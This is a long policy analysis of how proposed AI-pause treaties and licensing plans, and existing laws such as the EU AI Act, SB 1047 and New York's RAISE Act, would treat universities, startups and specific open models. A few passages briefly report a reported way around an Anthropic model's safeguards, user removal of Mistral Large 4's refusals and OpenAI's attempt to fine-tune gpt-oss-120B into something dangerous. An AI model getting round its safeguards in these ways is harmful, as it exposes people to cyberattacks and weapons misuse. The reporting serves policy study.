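The university would still have to follow the treaty's research rules if it gave up the chips. Governments would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. A professor could not supervise a thesis on a banned topic or explain its methods in a lecture. The restricted subjects include more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them, so the rules would apply to electrical engineering departments as well as computer science departments. The agency could class some of this work as "controlled" instead of banned and let it continue under monitoring.

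Restricting academic research could do a lot of harm, since academics invented nearly all the core technologies behind AI, according to Klyman and colleagues. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary. They expect it to do little damage outside the field and more within it.

Enforcement would also affect individual academics. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and the agency could monitor where those people worked next. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, so officials would have many more people to cover if they looked beyond the companies. They also suggest funding AI researchers whose subject had become illegal, through a scheme like the international centre that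 kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs in the 1990s.

American universities might have some protection that the draft doesn't offer, because courts have long held that the First Amendment covers academic freedom.

### Hobbyists

The MIRI draft would affect hobbyists much less. Someone with a single H100 would not have to register it, and governments would make only "reasonable efforts" to watch chip sales for signs that somebody was assembling a large cluster. A person with a gaming computer would be far below the limit.

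Hobbyists who work together might not be exempt. The limit also covers chips in different places that work on one job, and it equals at most about 160 home computers, so 200 volunteers who linked their computers to train one model would probably exceed it. The research rules also restrict methods for training across scattered machines, which such a project would need.

Scher and colleagues say the limit may need to drop, for example to 8 H100-equivalents, and the head of the agency could make that change alone for 30 days. A lab with two eight-chip servers, which previously had no duties, would then have to meet all the requirements.

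### PauseAI's billion parameters

PauseAI also exempts people only by size, but its example threshold for approval is 1 billion parameters, however little computing the project needs. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, on 10 billion tokens of text would take about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, or 25 hours on one H100. A student who wanted to do this would still need an international agency's permission.

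Many academic language models are larger than that. Industry's models are on average 29 times larger than academic ones, according to research in *Science* cited by the consultancy BCG (2026), and Klyman and colleagues put the ratio at 50. An academic model 29 to 50 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3 would still have 13 to 23 billion parameters. This is a rough estimate, because the ratios are averages and DeepSeek-V3 is very large. Even TinyLlama, which researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design deliberately made small, has 1.1 billion parameters and would have needed approval.

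PauseAI gives one billion parameters only as an example, so an agency could set a higher limit and exempt most university work without a special rule. A limit in FLOP would suit students even better because it would track how much computation they use.

Hobbyists would face a different kind of restriction if training became much cheaper. PauseAI suggests considering limits on progress in computer hardware, including chip design, in case people could one day train a superintelligence on consumer machines. Hobbyists could still own a computer without a permit, but the computers on sale would be less powerful than they would have been without the limits.

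### ControlAI's licences

ControlAI's brief for US legislators has no exemption for academics, startups or low-risk developers, but its high thresholds have much the same effect. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 64 H100s would need five years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a typical university would never need a training licence.

A university with a central cluster of 300 H100s might need a compute licence, because the cluster is about three times the limit of 10^17 FLOP per second. ControlAI's UK brief and its general brief for other countries use the same figures. None of these documents specifies whether a university's machine room counts as a data centre, or which number format to use when measuring FLOP. At the usual 16-bit rating, 64 H100s are under the limit at about 6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, but at their 8-bit rating, which is twice as high, they are over it. The licence's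 identity checks would presumably apply to students and visiting researchers.

The application licence matters more for small companies, since many startups build products on other companies' models. Automatic approval for products that closely resemble licensed ones would help a two-person firm that copied an existing tutoring service. A firm with a new idea would go through the full review, and its larger rivals could then get automatic approval for similar products.

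A licence could also be harder for small firms to afford. ControlAI suggests funding the regulator through fees on the companies it regulates, as the US Food and Drug Administration does, but mentions no discount for small applicants. In the UK version, applicants for a training licence would need risk plans that match the commitments made, mainly by large AI companies, at the 2024 Seoul AI Summit.

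In June 2025, Apart Research ran a hackathon on ControlAI's proposals. One entrant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, criticised "a lack of equity in the licensing framework" of *A Narrow Path*, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research*. The summary doesn't specify who would lose out, so the complaint could concern small companies or poorer countries.

### The Center for AI Policy's fast track

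The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, came closer to an explicit exemption for harmless work. Its 2023 proposal for licensing frontier AI defined the term broadly to avoid missing dangerous models. One of the people behind the proposal, replying to critics online, said a fast track would exempt models that met the definition but were clearly not dangerous. The group also planned to recommend tiers, in which lower-tier developers would report their work but not need a licence.

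The same person, speaking personally, did not expect the rules to affect the vast majority of AI developers outside the large laboratories, except those who built on the laboratories' models. The group intended to exempt existing open models, but the author wanted to stop developers from releasing stronger ones. A startup that adapted each new open model from a company like Meta could therefore have kept using the current version but would not have received a stronger one.

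A fast track exempts low-risk projects, whoever runs them, so a small company with a worrying model would still need a licence. The benefit to everyone else would depend on how quickly an official could decide that a model was clearly harmless. If that took months, a student with a one-year project would find the fast track little better than applying for a licence.

### Would the rules entrench large companies?

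Howard's warning about concentrated power was partly about entrenched companies, which he thought would know more about their models than the governments trying to control them. A simpler version of the objection is that a risk plan takes a similar amount of work at a company with ten employees as at one with ten thousand, so the larger company can manage it more easily.

This objection is strongest against ControlAI's scheme, which would let licensed companies keep training models above 10^25 FLOP. It is weaker for the smallest firms. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a run of that size takes about 2.8 million H100-hours, or more than $5 million at $2 an hour. Anyone who needs a training licence is already spending millions, so a risk plan would add only modestly to their costs. The burden would fall mainly on growing companies about to compete with the leaders for the first time.

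The MIRI draft would reduce leading companies' advantage in new training. Under its 10^24 FLOP cap, a company with a million chips couldn't legally train a larger new model than a university that runs 64 chips for six months. But leading companies could keep selling their strongest closed models from before the treaty, while startups, unable to train rivals, would have to build on the old open models. PauseAI's plan is harder on small developers. It bans the largest runs for everyone unless their safety is guaranteed, so people training smaller models would do most of the work of seeking permission.

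Scott Alexander defends the chip controls in Plan A in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Plan A is a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would track AI chips and jointly limit AI development. Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Alexander argues that these rules would not affect ordinary people, because an H100 chip costs about $40,000 and no cheaper device can contain one. Linking many weak devices works badly, and the largest training run across scattered machines has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. By Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers.

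This is a good answer to people who fear for their laptops, but universities and startups buy AI chips. Alexander compares the rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. He says the medicine rules add little to the price but cause doctors and patients a great deal of aggravation through forms, arguments with pharmacists and occasional shortages. A university lab that needed four H100s would face similar aggravation, and the paperwork might fall to a doctoral student, whereas Google could hire staff to handle it.

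Plan A would also stop large companies from releasing new open models after 2030, which Alexander accepts is a real drawback. In exchange, companies would have to publish the research behind their models, so that any company with enough compute could build something comparable. The planners predict that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute, which would spread power among large companies. A university with a few hundred chips could read the published research but wouldn't have enough compute to train the model, whereas today it can download the weights of an open model.

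Alexander doubts that governments would adopt both halves of the bargain. He warns that a less idealistic government could ban open models without requiring research to be published, which would leave small developers with neither the models nor the research.

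## What would each plan do with particular models?

The six cases are three open models that people can download today, a reinforcement-learning upgrade of an older open model, a small university model and a medical-imaging model. "Old" means the developer published the model before the plan took effect. "New" means someone trains an identical model afterwards. "Unclear" means the plan's wording doesn't settle the question.

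Most of the results depend on training compute, which developers often don't report directly. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes training compute as challenging to estimate, and the institute records how confident it is in its figures. Scher and colleagues took their figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B from Epoch AI's data, and they warn that only some models have confident estimates.

| Case and estimated training FLOP | PauseAI, old | PauseAI, new | ControlAI, old | ControlAI, new | Scher and colleagues (MIRI), old | Scher and colleagues (MIRI), new |
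|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24) | May keep; use unclear | Banned for its capability | May keep; use unclear | No training licence; safety case unclear | Allowed | Banned |
| gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24) | May keep; use unclear | Banned for its capability | May keep; use unclear | No training licence; safety case unclear | Allowed | Banned |
| Mistral Large 4 (uncertain) | May keep; use unclear | Banned for its capability, perhaps also its size | May keep; use unclear | Unclear | Allowed | Almost certainly banned |
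| Upgrade of an old open model (3 × 10^23) | May keep; use unclear | Unclear | May keep; use unclear | Unclear | Allowed | Banned |
| University model (1.2 × 10^21) | May keep; use unclear | Needs approval | May keep; use unclear | No training licence; safety case unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
| Medical-imaging model (about 10^21 or less) | May keep; use unclear | Training allowed; deployment unclear | May keep; use unclear | No training licence; safety case unclear | Allowed | Allowed |

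The results for old models hardly vary because their training is already over. The unclear entries come from PauseAI's undefined rule on deployments and ControlAI's demand for safety cases. The MIRI draft would let people run all six models.

No plan is the strictest for every new model. The MIRI draft bans the upgrade, which the other two plans don't clearly restrict. The MIRI draft doesn't restrict the university model, but PauseAI would make the university ask for permission. ControlAI has the loosest compute limits, but its safety case requirement has no minimum size and, read literally, could apply to all six models.

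### DeepSeek-R1

An existing copy of R1 would be as easy to keep using as DeepSeek-V3, because the two models are the same size. Under the MIRI draft, a company could run R1 in its own building without inspectors.

Training R1 anew would break MIRI's training cap. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the reinforcement learning took 6 × 10^23, for a total of 3.6 × 10^24, which matches the rounded figure that Scher and colleagues give. The run would be legal only if the true total were less than a third of that estimate. R1 is well below the limit of 10^25 FLOP that PauseAI and ControlAI share, since the true total would have to be almost three times the estimate to exceed it.

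PauseAI would still ban the run under its capability test. The two plans would differ on a model of R1's size that nobody expected to match GPT-4, perhaps because its developer trained it on a language with little written material. PauseAI would require approval for that run, while the MIRI draft would ban it.

Under ControlAI's plan, the developer wouldn't need a training licence, but it might break the ban on AI improving AI if it trained its model on another model's answers, as DeepSeek did when it used R1's answers to train V3.

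### gpt-oss-120B

Training gpt-oss-120B took about 2.1 million H100-hours. That is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the speed MIRI assumes, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran 16-bit calculations at half their rated speed. The estimate of 5 × 10^24 FLOP lies between these figures, and the whole range is above MIRI's cap and below 10^25 FLOP.

PauseAI's capability test again gives a different result from its compute test. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many benchmark scores into one index, on which gpt-oss-120B scores 139.6 (range 134.5 to 142.7) and the original GPT-4 scores 125.8. Even the bottom of the range is well above GPT-4's score, so the ban would cover a new copy.

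The safety record of gpt-oss-120B might matter more under the other rules. OpenAI found that the model, as released, was below the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Its testers then fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to try to make it dangerous in biology and chemistry and in hacking, and the company's safety advisers concluded that it still did not reach "High".

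OpenAI's failed attempt to make gpt-oss-120B dangerous is close to the evidence that an open model would need for a safety case, because it covers what strangers could do with the weights. The model would therefore probably have its best chance of legal retraining under ControlAI's plan. PauseAI might accept similar evidence for deployment, though it wants independent testers and OpenAI tested its own model. For training, PauseAI asks for a guarantee of safety, which such a test does not provide. The MIRI draft would ban the retraining regardless of the test results, unless the agency granted an exemption.

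### Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral offered Large 4 as a public preview in October 2026 and continued training it. It published the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Large 4 is therefore open, and it would count as an existing model if a plan took effect now.

Mistral Large 4 would just fit under MIRI's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored chips if its weights were compressed to one byte each. A trillion weights would then take up 1,000 gigabytes, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, the model would need about 25 H100s, so a company could not run it on its own premises without inspectors and would have to move to a monitored site.

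PauseAI's ban covers models with more than 10^12 parameters, and Mistral says Large 4 has 1 trillion, which is exactly the limit. If that figure is rounded, the true count could be slightly above or below the limit. The exact count doesn't matter, because the capability test would cover a new copy anyway. Mistral claims that Large 4, released more than three years after GPT-4, is the best open model for coding and among the most capable open models overall.

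The training compute is harder to estimate. If Mistral used as much compute per parameter as DeepSeek did for V3, the total would be about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a guess, since the two companies may have used different amounts of text and activated different shares of the parameters on each token. Mistral would have had to use less than a quarter of that total to stay within MIRI's cap. A little over twice that total would have passed ControlAI's licensing threshold, so it is unclear whether a new copy would need a training licence.

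Test scores can't establish how much compute a model was trained with. Epoch AI has used them to find candidates for its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It looked for models that matched the weakest of three early models known to have passed that figure, then estimated each candidate's compute separately. For several models, the developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate. A high score is weak evidence of a large training run because developers now need less compute to reach the same score.

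If the MIRI draft had taken effect in mid-October, after this model's preview but before its release, the remaining reinforcement learning would have come under the draft's 10^23 FLOP cap on modifying old models. Mistral reports that three weeks of extra reinforcement learning raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 28 to 41 per cent. The company could still have published the preview version, but perhaps not the improved one.

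Mistral says the model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious hacking requests, but users could remove those refusals. If PauseAI's agency had to approve the release, it would therefore have to judge how well the model can find, reproduce and repair software flaws. The model scores 51 per cent on an index that measures this ability.

### A reinforcement-learning upgrade of 3 × 10^23 FLOP

If a developer finished and published this upgrade before the MIRI draft took effect, the result would be an old model, which everyone could keep. Doing the same work afterward would be illegal because it uses three times the FLOP that the draft allows in one post-training run.

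At the speed MIRI assumes, the upgrade would take about 83,000 H100-hours, or seven months on 16 H100s. Reinforcement learning usually keeps chips less busy than MIRI assumes. At the rate implied by Nvidia's figures for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the upgrade would take 280,000 to 420,000 H100-hours.

Most researchers who use the method work on a much smaller scale. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports runs on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that each took 60 to 72 hours on four H200s, which have the same rated arithmetic speed as the H100. The longest used 288 GPU-hours, or about 10^21 FLOP at MIRI's assumed speed, which is a tenth of the amount that requires approval.

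Projects that adapt an existing model to a new language come closer to the cap. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 H200-hours of continued pre-training (more training on large amounts of text), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At MIRI's assumed speed, that is about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, almost twice the post-training cap. But each stage would be legal if counted separately. The longest stage took about 25,000 hours, or 9 × 10^22 FLOP, and would need approval, while the reinforcement learning took 763 hours and would not.

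The project's legality would therefore depend on whether inspectors treated the stages as one run, which the draft leaves open, and on how fast the chips ran. Scher and colleagues call their assumed speed optimistic, and at half that speed the whole project would be just under the cap.

The draft treaty is similarly ambiguous about new models. Suppose a developer trains a model from scratch with 5 × 10^23 FLOP under the treaty, then adds reinforcement learning with another 3 × 10^23. The total is below the 10^24 cap on new training. But the draft defines post-training as any run after a model's pre-training, so the second stage would break the 10^23 cap on post-training. According to the notes, that cap is meant for models that predate the treaty, and on that reading the developer could go ahead if the inspectors approved.

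It is unclear how the other two plans would treat upgrades. PauseAI's rules might ban this upgrade, require approval for it or leave it unrestricted, depending on whether they cover further training of an existing model.

Under ControlAI's plan, whether a developer needs a training licence might depend more on which model it upgrades than on the size of the upgrade. Upgrading R1 would bring its total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer would not need a licence whether or not the regulator counted the original training. The same upgrade to Llama 3.1 405B would need one if the regulator did count it.

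### A university model with 2 billion parameters

The model learns from 100 billion tokens of text. Running a language model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, which gives the usual figure of six:

6 × (2 × 10^9 parameters) × (10^11 tokens) = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

One H100 would need two weeks for this training run at MIRI's assumed speed, and 16 would need 21 hours. The formula is approximate and leaves out failed attempts and test runs, but the true amount of compute would have to be more than eight times the estimate to reach 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's approval rules start. The university could train and publish the model without telling the agency, provided it used no banned research. But training nine full-size versions would exceed 10^22 FLOP if inspectors counted them as one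 search for the best settings.

PauseAI would require approval because the model has 2 billion parameters, twice the threshold it gives as an example. The university could avoid this by training a model with 900 million parameters on 220 billion tokens, which takes almost the same compute. A rule based on parameters would push students towards smaller models trained on more text, with no obvious gain in safety. The ban on training with copyrighted material could still apply to the smaller model, and the university might need approval to publish its weights.

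ControlAI's training licence starts at more than 8,000 times the compute this model needs. It is unclear whether the university would have to write a safety case, though one for a model this weak might be short. If students had already published the model, its users could keep it under any of the plans, and it would run on an ordinary laptop.

### A narrow medical-imaging model

Medical AI projects can be small. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) used a little over 300 GPU-hours, including pilots and checks. That would be about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP if every chip had been an H100, but most were slower. The project trained a system that checks written reports on chest X-rays, so the figure is only a guide to what an image classifier might need. It suggests that a hospital could train one under the MIRI draft without asking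 for an exemption.

PauseAI's training ban wouldn't cover a narrow system like a hospital's image classifier. These classifiers often have fewer than 100 million parameters, so they would also be below PauseAI's example threshold for approval. But the rule on deployments has no exception for narrow systems, so a hospital might be free to train the model and still need an international agency's permission to use it on patients. It might also need permission to keep using an older model.

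Under ControlAI's plan, the hospital might have to write a safety case, since the plan doesn't exempt narrow systems. In practice, a medical device would need a regulator's approval before hospitals used it, and the evidence for that approval might also support the safety case.

The system is harder to classify if the hospital fine-tunes a general image-and-text model to read scans. Its purpose would be narrow, but it could still write letters or computer code. PauseAI doesn't specify whether a system's purpose or its range of abilities makes it narrow. The distinction would matter less under the MIRI draft, which requires no permission for a small fine-tune of either kind of model.

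The order of strictness would reverse for a larger model. If a medical-imaging model took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, PauseAI's ban still wouldn't cover it and ControlAI's plan still wouldn't require a training licence, but the MIRI draft would prohibit the training run unless the agency granted an exemption.

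## Do existing laws make similar exemptions?

Several AI laws and rules already exempt open models, small models or universities from some requirements. These rules mostly require documents, safety plans or export licences, and none caps the size of a training run, as the MIRI draft would. Lawmakers give up less by exempting a developer from paperwork than from a ban, so these exemptions are only a rough guide to what they would accept under the campaign groups' plans.

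### Open-source models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on those who develop general-purpose AI models and place them on the EU market. As a guideline, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The 2-billion-parameter university model took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, far below that threshold.

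The European Commission's *Article 53*, a copy of the Act's text as amended to July 2026, lists four main duties. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation that regulators can ask to see;
- give information to companies that build products on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models don't have to meet the first two requirements. They also don't have to appoint a representative in the EU if they are based outside it, according to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, so a small laboratory that publishes a general-purpose model has some paperwork.

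The Act counts a model as open source only if the developer publishes its weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. Meta forbade military use of its open models, and a licence with a restriction like that might not qualify.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, while DeepSeek-R1 is below it, at about 3.6 × 10^24. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

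PauseAI's proposed ban and ControlAI's proposed training licence use the same threshold. Under the AI Act, though, Meta may train a model above that threshold and publish it without permission, as long as it meets the Act's risk-management requirements.

The Act is also clearer than PauseAI's proposal on whether publishing weights counts as a release. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) lists direct download among the ways of placing a model on the market, so the Commission doesn't have to interpret a word like "deployment" broadly to cover an upload to Hugging Face.

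The Act exempts AI models developed and used solely for scientific research, as *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) explains, but its duties apply once somebody places such a model on the market. A university could therefore train a large model for its own experiments without these duties, but would take them on if it released the model. It is less clear whether they would apply to a student who shares a model for free, because the Act defines supply to the market as part of a commercial activity.

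A company couldn't qualify for this exemption by paying a university to train a model for its products, because research would not be the only purpose.

### Old and modified models in the EU

The EU AI Act gives older general-purpose models extra time to comply but does not permanently exempt them. Under *Article 111*, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. A 2026 amendment postponed several of the Act's other deadlines, but not this one.

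DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to produce its copyright policy and training summary. Because the duty falls on the provider, a hospital that downloaded R1 doesn't have to delete its copy if DeepSeek misses the deadline. A regulator might still act against the company or restrict the model's supply in Europe.

The deadline gives old models a weaker exemption than the MIRI draft, which exempts them indefinitely. But the duties that begin in 2027 are also much lighter than the draft's restrictions, and a provider can usually meet them without changing the model. A deadline would make little sense for a cap on training compute, because nobody can reduce the compute already used to train a model.

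A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is large enough, under Commission guidance of 18 July 2025 described in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. The guidance suggests that a change is large enough if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. Even then, the company's duties cover only the modification.

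Under this test, an outside company could use up to 10^24 FLOP to modify DeepSeek-V3 before becoming a provider, ten times the MIRI draft's cap on post-training. The cap would forbid the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, but another company could have done that training without becoming a provider under the EU's test.

A modifier often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, as with Mistral Large 4. In that case, the guidance uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in 24 days at the speed MIRI assumes. Very few hospitals or universities would use that much compute for fine-tuning.

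The transition date can also apply to modified versions. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that a modified model qualifies for the 2027 deadline if both it and the original were on the market before August 2025, and that neither qualifies if both came later. If an old model is modified after that date and the change is below a third, the modifier isn't a provider, so the deadline doesn't matter to it. If the change is larger, the new version would presumably count as a new model with duties from the start.

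### The US export rule of January 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued the first American export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with exceptions for companies from allied countries and some approved users. The law firm Perkins Coie gives the threshold as 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's line for systemic risk. The bureau didn't believe that any existing model had reached it, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

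Open models were exempt at any size. American export law doesn't apply to technology that has been "published", or made available to the public, and the bureau treated published weights the same way. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced published one, as the National Law Review explains. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, American companies could have exported the weights of closed models trained with up to that much compute without a licence.

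The rule also let a company download an open model, train it further and keep the result private without coming under the control, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. Perkins Coie and the National Law Review give that limit as 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent, while WilmerHale gives 10^25 or 10 per cent. Even 10^25 operations is 100 times the MIRI draft's cap on post-training. The control wouldn't apply at all if the company published its modified version.

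Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an American company would have needed a licence to sell a controlled model's weights to a Swiss bank, but not to publish the same weights for everyone. The guidelines for approved foreign data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), explicitly exempted intentional publication of weights, data or code.

Critics have called this exclusion a loophole that undercut the rule. If the rule was meant to keep dangerous abilities from hostile governments, it still left them free to download the strongest open models and fine-tune them for military use. The control would also have weakened whenever anyone, including a company outside American jurisdiction, published a larger model.

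The bureau accepted this partly because it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It pointed to a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the same department. NTIA had recommended that the government collect evidence about open models, compare it with set indicators of risk, and restrict the models only if the risks became serious enough, though it acknowledged that developers can't withdraw published weights.

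A licence would also have worked differently for open models, because the owner of a closed model can get permission to send it to one customer, while publishing weights makes them available in every country at once. Requiring a licence to publish weights would in practice have let a government agency decide whether American companies could release large open models at all, while foreign companies kept releasing theirs. That would have raised First Amendment questions.

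The exclusion made most sense while closed models were clearly stronger than open ones, because the control then protected something a hostile government couldn't download. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as estimated, that protection would have been short-lived. It would still have helped prevent theft of the newest models, which was much of what worried the bureau.

The Trump administration began to withdraw the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so nobody found out how it would have worked. Officials were told not to enforce it and the bureau promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

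### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing mass casualties or comparable disasters.

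The original developer would also have been responsible for modified versions of its covered model, unless somebody fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Whoever did so would have become the developer of the new version and taken on the duties. At the speed MIRI assumes for an H100 and a price of $2 an hour, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $17 million, so both conditions would have been met at around the same scale.

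A hospital that fine-tuned a covered open model would therefore have had none of the bill's duties as a developer. The company that published the model would have carried the risk, even though it couldn't see what the hospital or other users were doing. Developers of open models objected that they couldn't be responsible for what strangers did. The counter-argument is that a company can find out in advance what strangers are likely to achieve, as OpenAI did when its testers tried to make gpt-oss-120B dangerous before releasing it. If a cheap modification would make a model capable of mass harm, the company about to publish it is the last one able to prevent this.

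The shutdown duty made more allowance for open models. It applied only to copies and modified versions that the developer controlled, so a company wouldn't have broken the law if copies held by others kept running. ControlAI's brief for American legislators asks for similar shutdown plans but has no such limit.

Existing open models would hardly have been affected. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest at the time, was trained with less than half the compute needed for coverage. The $100 million threshold would have protected universities and small companies.

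Newsom objected to the threshold in his veto message. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His criticism also applies to other plans that exempt models by size, including the MIRI draft.

### New York's RAISE Act

Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble a law California had passed that autumn. The amended act places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

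The Act exempts accredited colleges and universities as long as they are doing academic research. The exemption makes little difference for now because no ordinary university would come near the threshold of 10^26 operations. A cluster of 300 H100s would need about ten years to reach it at MIRI's assumed speed. The exemption could matter for a consortium of universities with a shared supercomputer.

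The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also addressed the possibility that a company could have an exempt developer train a model for it. If one developer transferred all its rights in a model to another, the new owner would take over the duties. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The MIRI draft has no such rule.

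The Act has no exemption for open models. The June 2025 version defined deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which closely describes publishing its weights. A large company that released a frontier model openly would have had the same duties as one that sold access to it.

### The export action against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict a particular model for the first time. At the start of the month President Trump had signed an executive order for voluntary testing of advanced models before release, which expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic to impose export controls on its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon had told officials about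 a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks.

Anthropic responded by cutting off access for all users, including those in the United States. Two weeks later, the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. Although the weights had never left the country, the government apparently treated foreign users' access as an export. Reddie notes that the legal basis for this is debatable.

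An order like this works only while one company controls the model. Reddie says open models have so far avoided the 2025 control on weights because nobody can practically contain them after publication. The bureau doesn't enforce that control in any case.

The June action left open whether the department could order a company not to publish weights, because it concerned models that Anthropic had no plans to publish. The practical objection doesn't apply before publication, when a model is still on the company's servers, as Mythos 5 was.

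The administration then left open models out of its voluntary testing scheme, which it finalised in early August but did not publish. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the administration might want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones. However, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told AI companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the scheme to open models.

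As long as the exemption lasts, the government can hold back a closed model while an open model with similar abilities faces no review. Judging by the risks, the opposite would make more sense, because a mistake with a closed model is easier to correct. The difference arises because the government has been using tools that depend on a company that can refuse customers.

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that often criticizes the administration, argues that such steps amount to licensing without public rules. The Center accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants any restriction, including one on an open model, to be disclosed, open to challenge in court and possibly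 reversible by Congress. PauseAI's approval rule for deployments has none of these safeguards so far.

### Which exemptions do lawmakers accept?

The table compares the four written rules. The June 2026 action isn't included, because it was an order to one company.

| | EU AI Act | US export rule (withdrawn) | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New open models** | Two of four main duties lifted, unless the model has systemic risk | Exempt at any size | No exemption | No exemption |
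| **Models already released** | Until August 2027 to comply | Exempt if published | Largest duties came before training | Duties begin in January 2027 |
| **Modified models** | Modifier responsible above about a third of the original compute | Closed versions exempt up to at least 10^25 operations | Modifier responsible from 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Distilled models covered above $5 million (2025 text) |
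| **Main threshold** | 10^23 FLOP for basic duties, 10^25 for systemic risk | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations |
| **Universities and small developers** | Research exempt until release | Protected by the threshold | Protected by the threshold | Universities exempt for research; lighter duties below $500 million in revenue |

Lawmakers have been most willing to exempt developers by size. The California and New York measures both start at 10^26 operations, 10,000 times the level at which the MIRI draft would require inspectors' approval. Both states could therefore promise to leave universities and startups alone, which would be much harder at the MIRI draft's level.

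Existing laws have also been generous to people who modify models. The EU's test and the American export rule both allowed further training on a scale that the MIRI draft would ban, and SB 1047 left responsibility for smaller changes with the original developer. The MIRI draft's cap on post-training is meant to stop open models from improving, which none of these rules was meant to do. A legislature that adopted the cap would take away a freedom that existing law allows and that hospitals and startups already use on a small scale.

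None of the four rules makes it illegal to keep a copy of a model. The EU's deadline applies to the company that released the old model, and the American export rule did not restrict published weights. The three campaign plans largely agree with the laws on this point.

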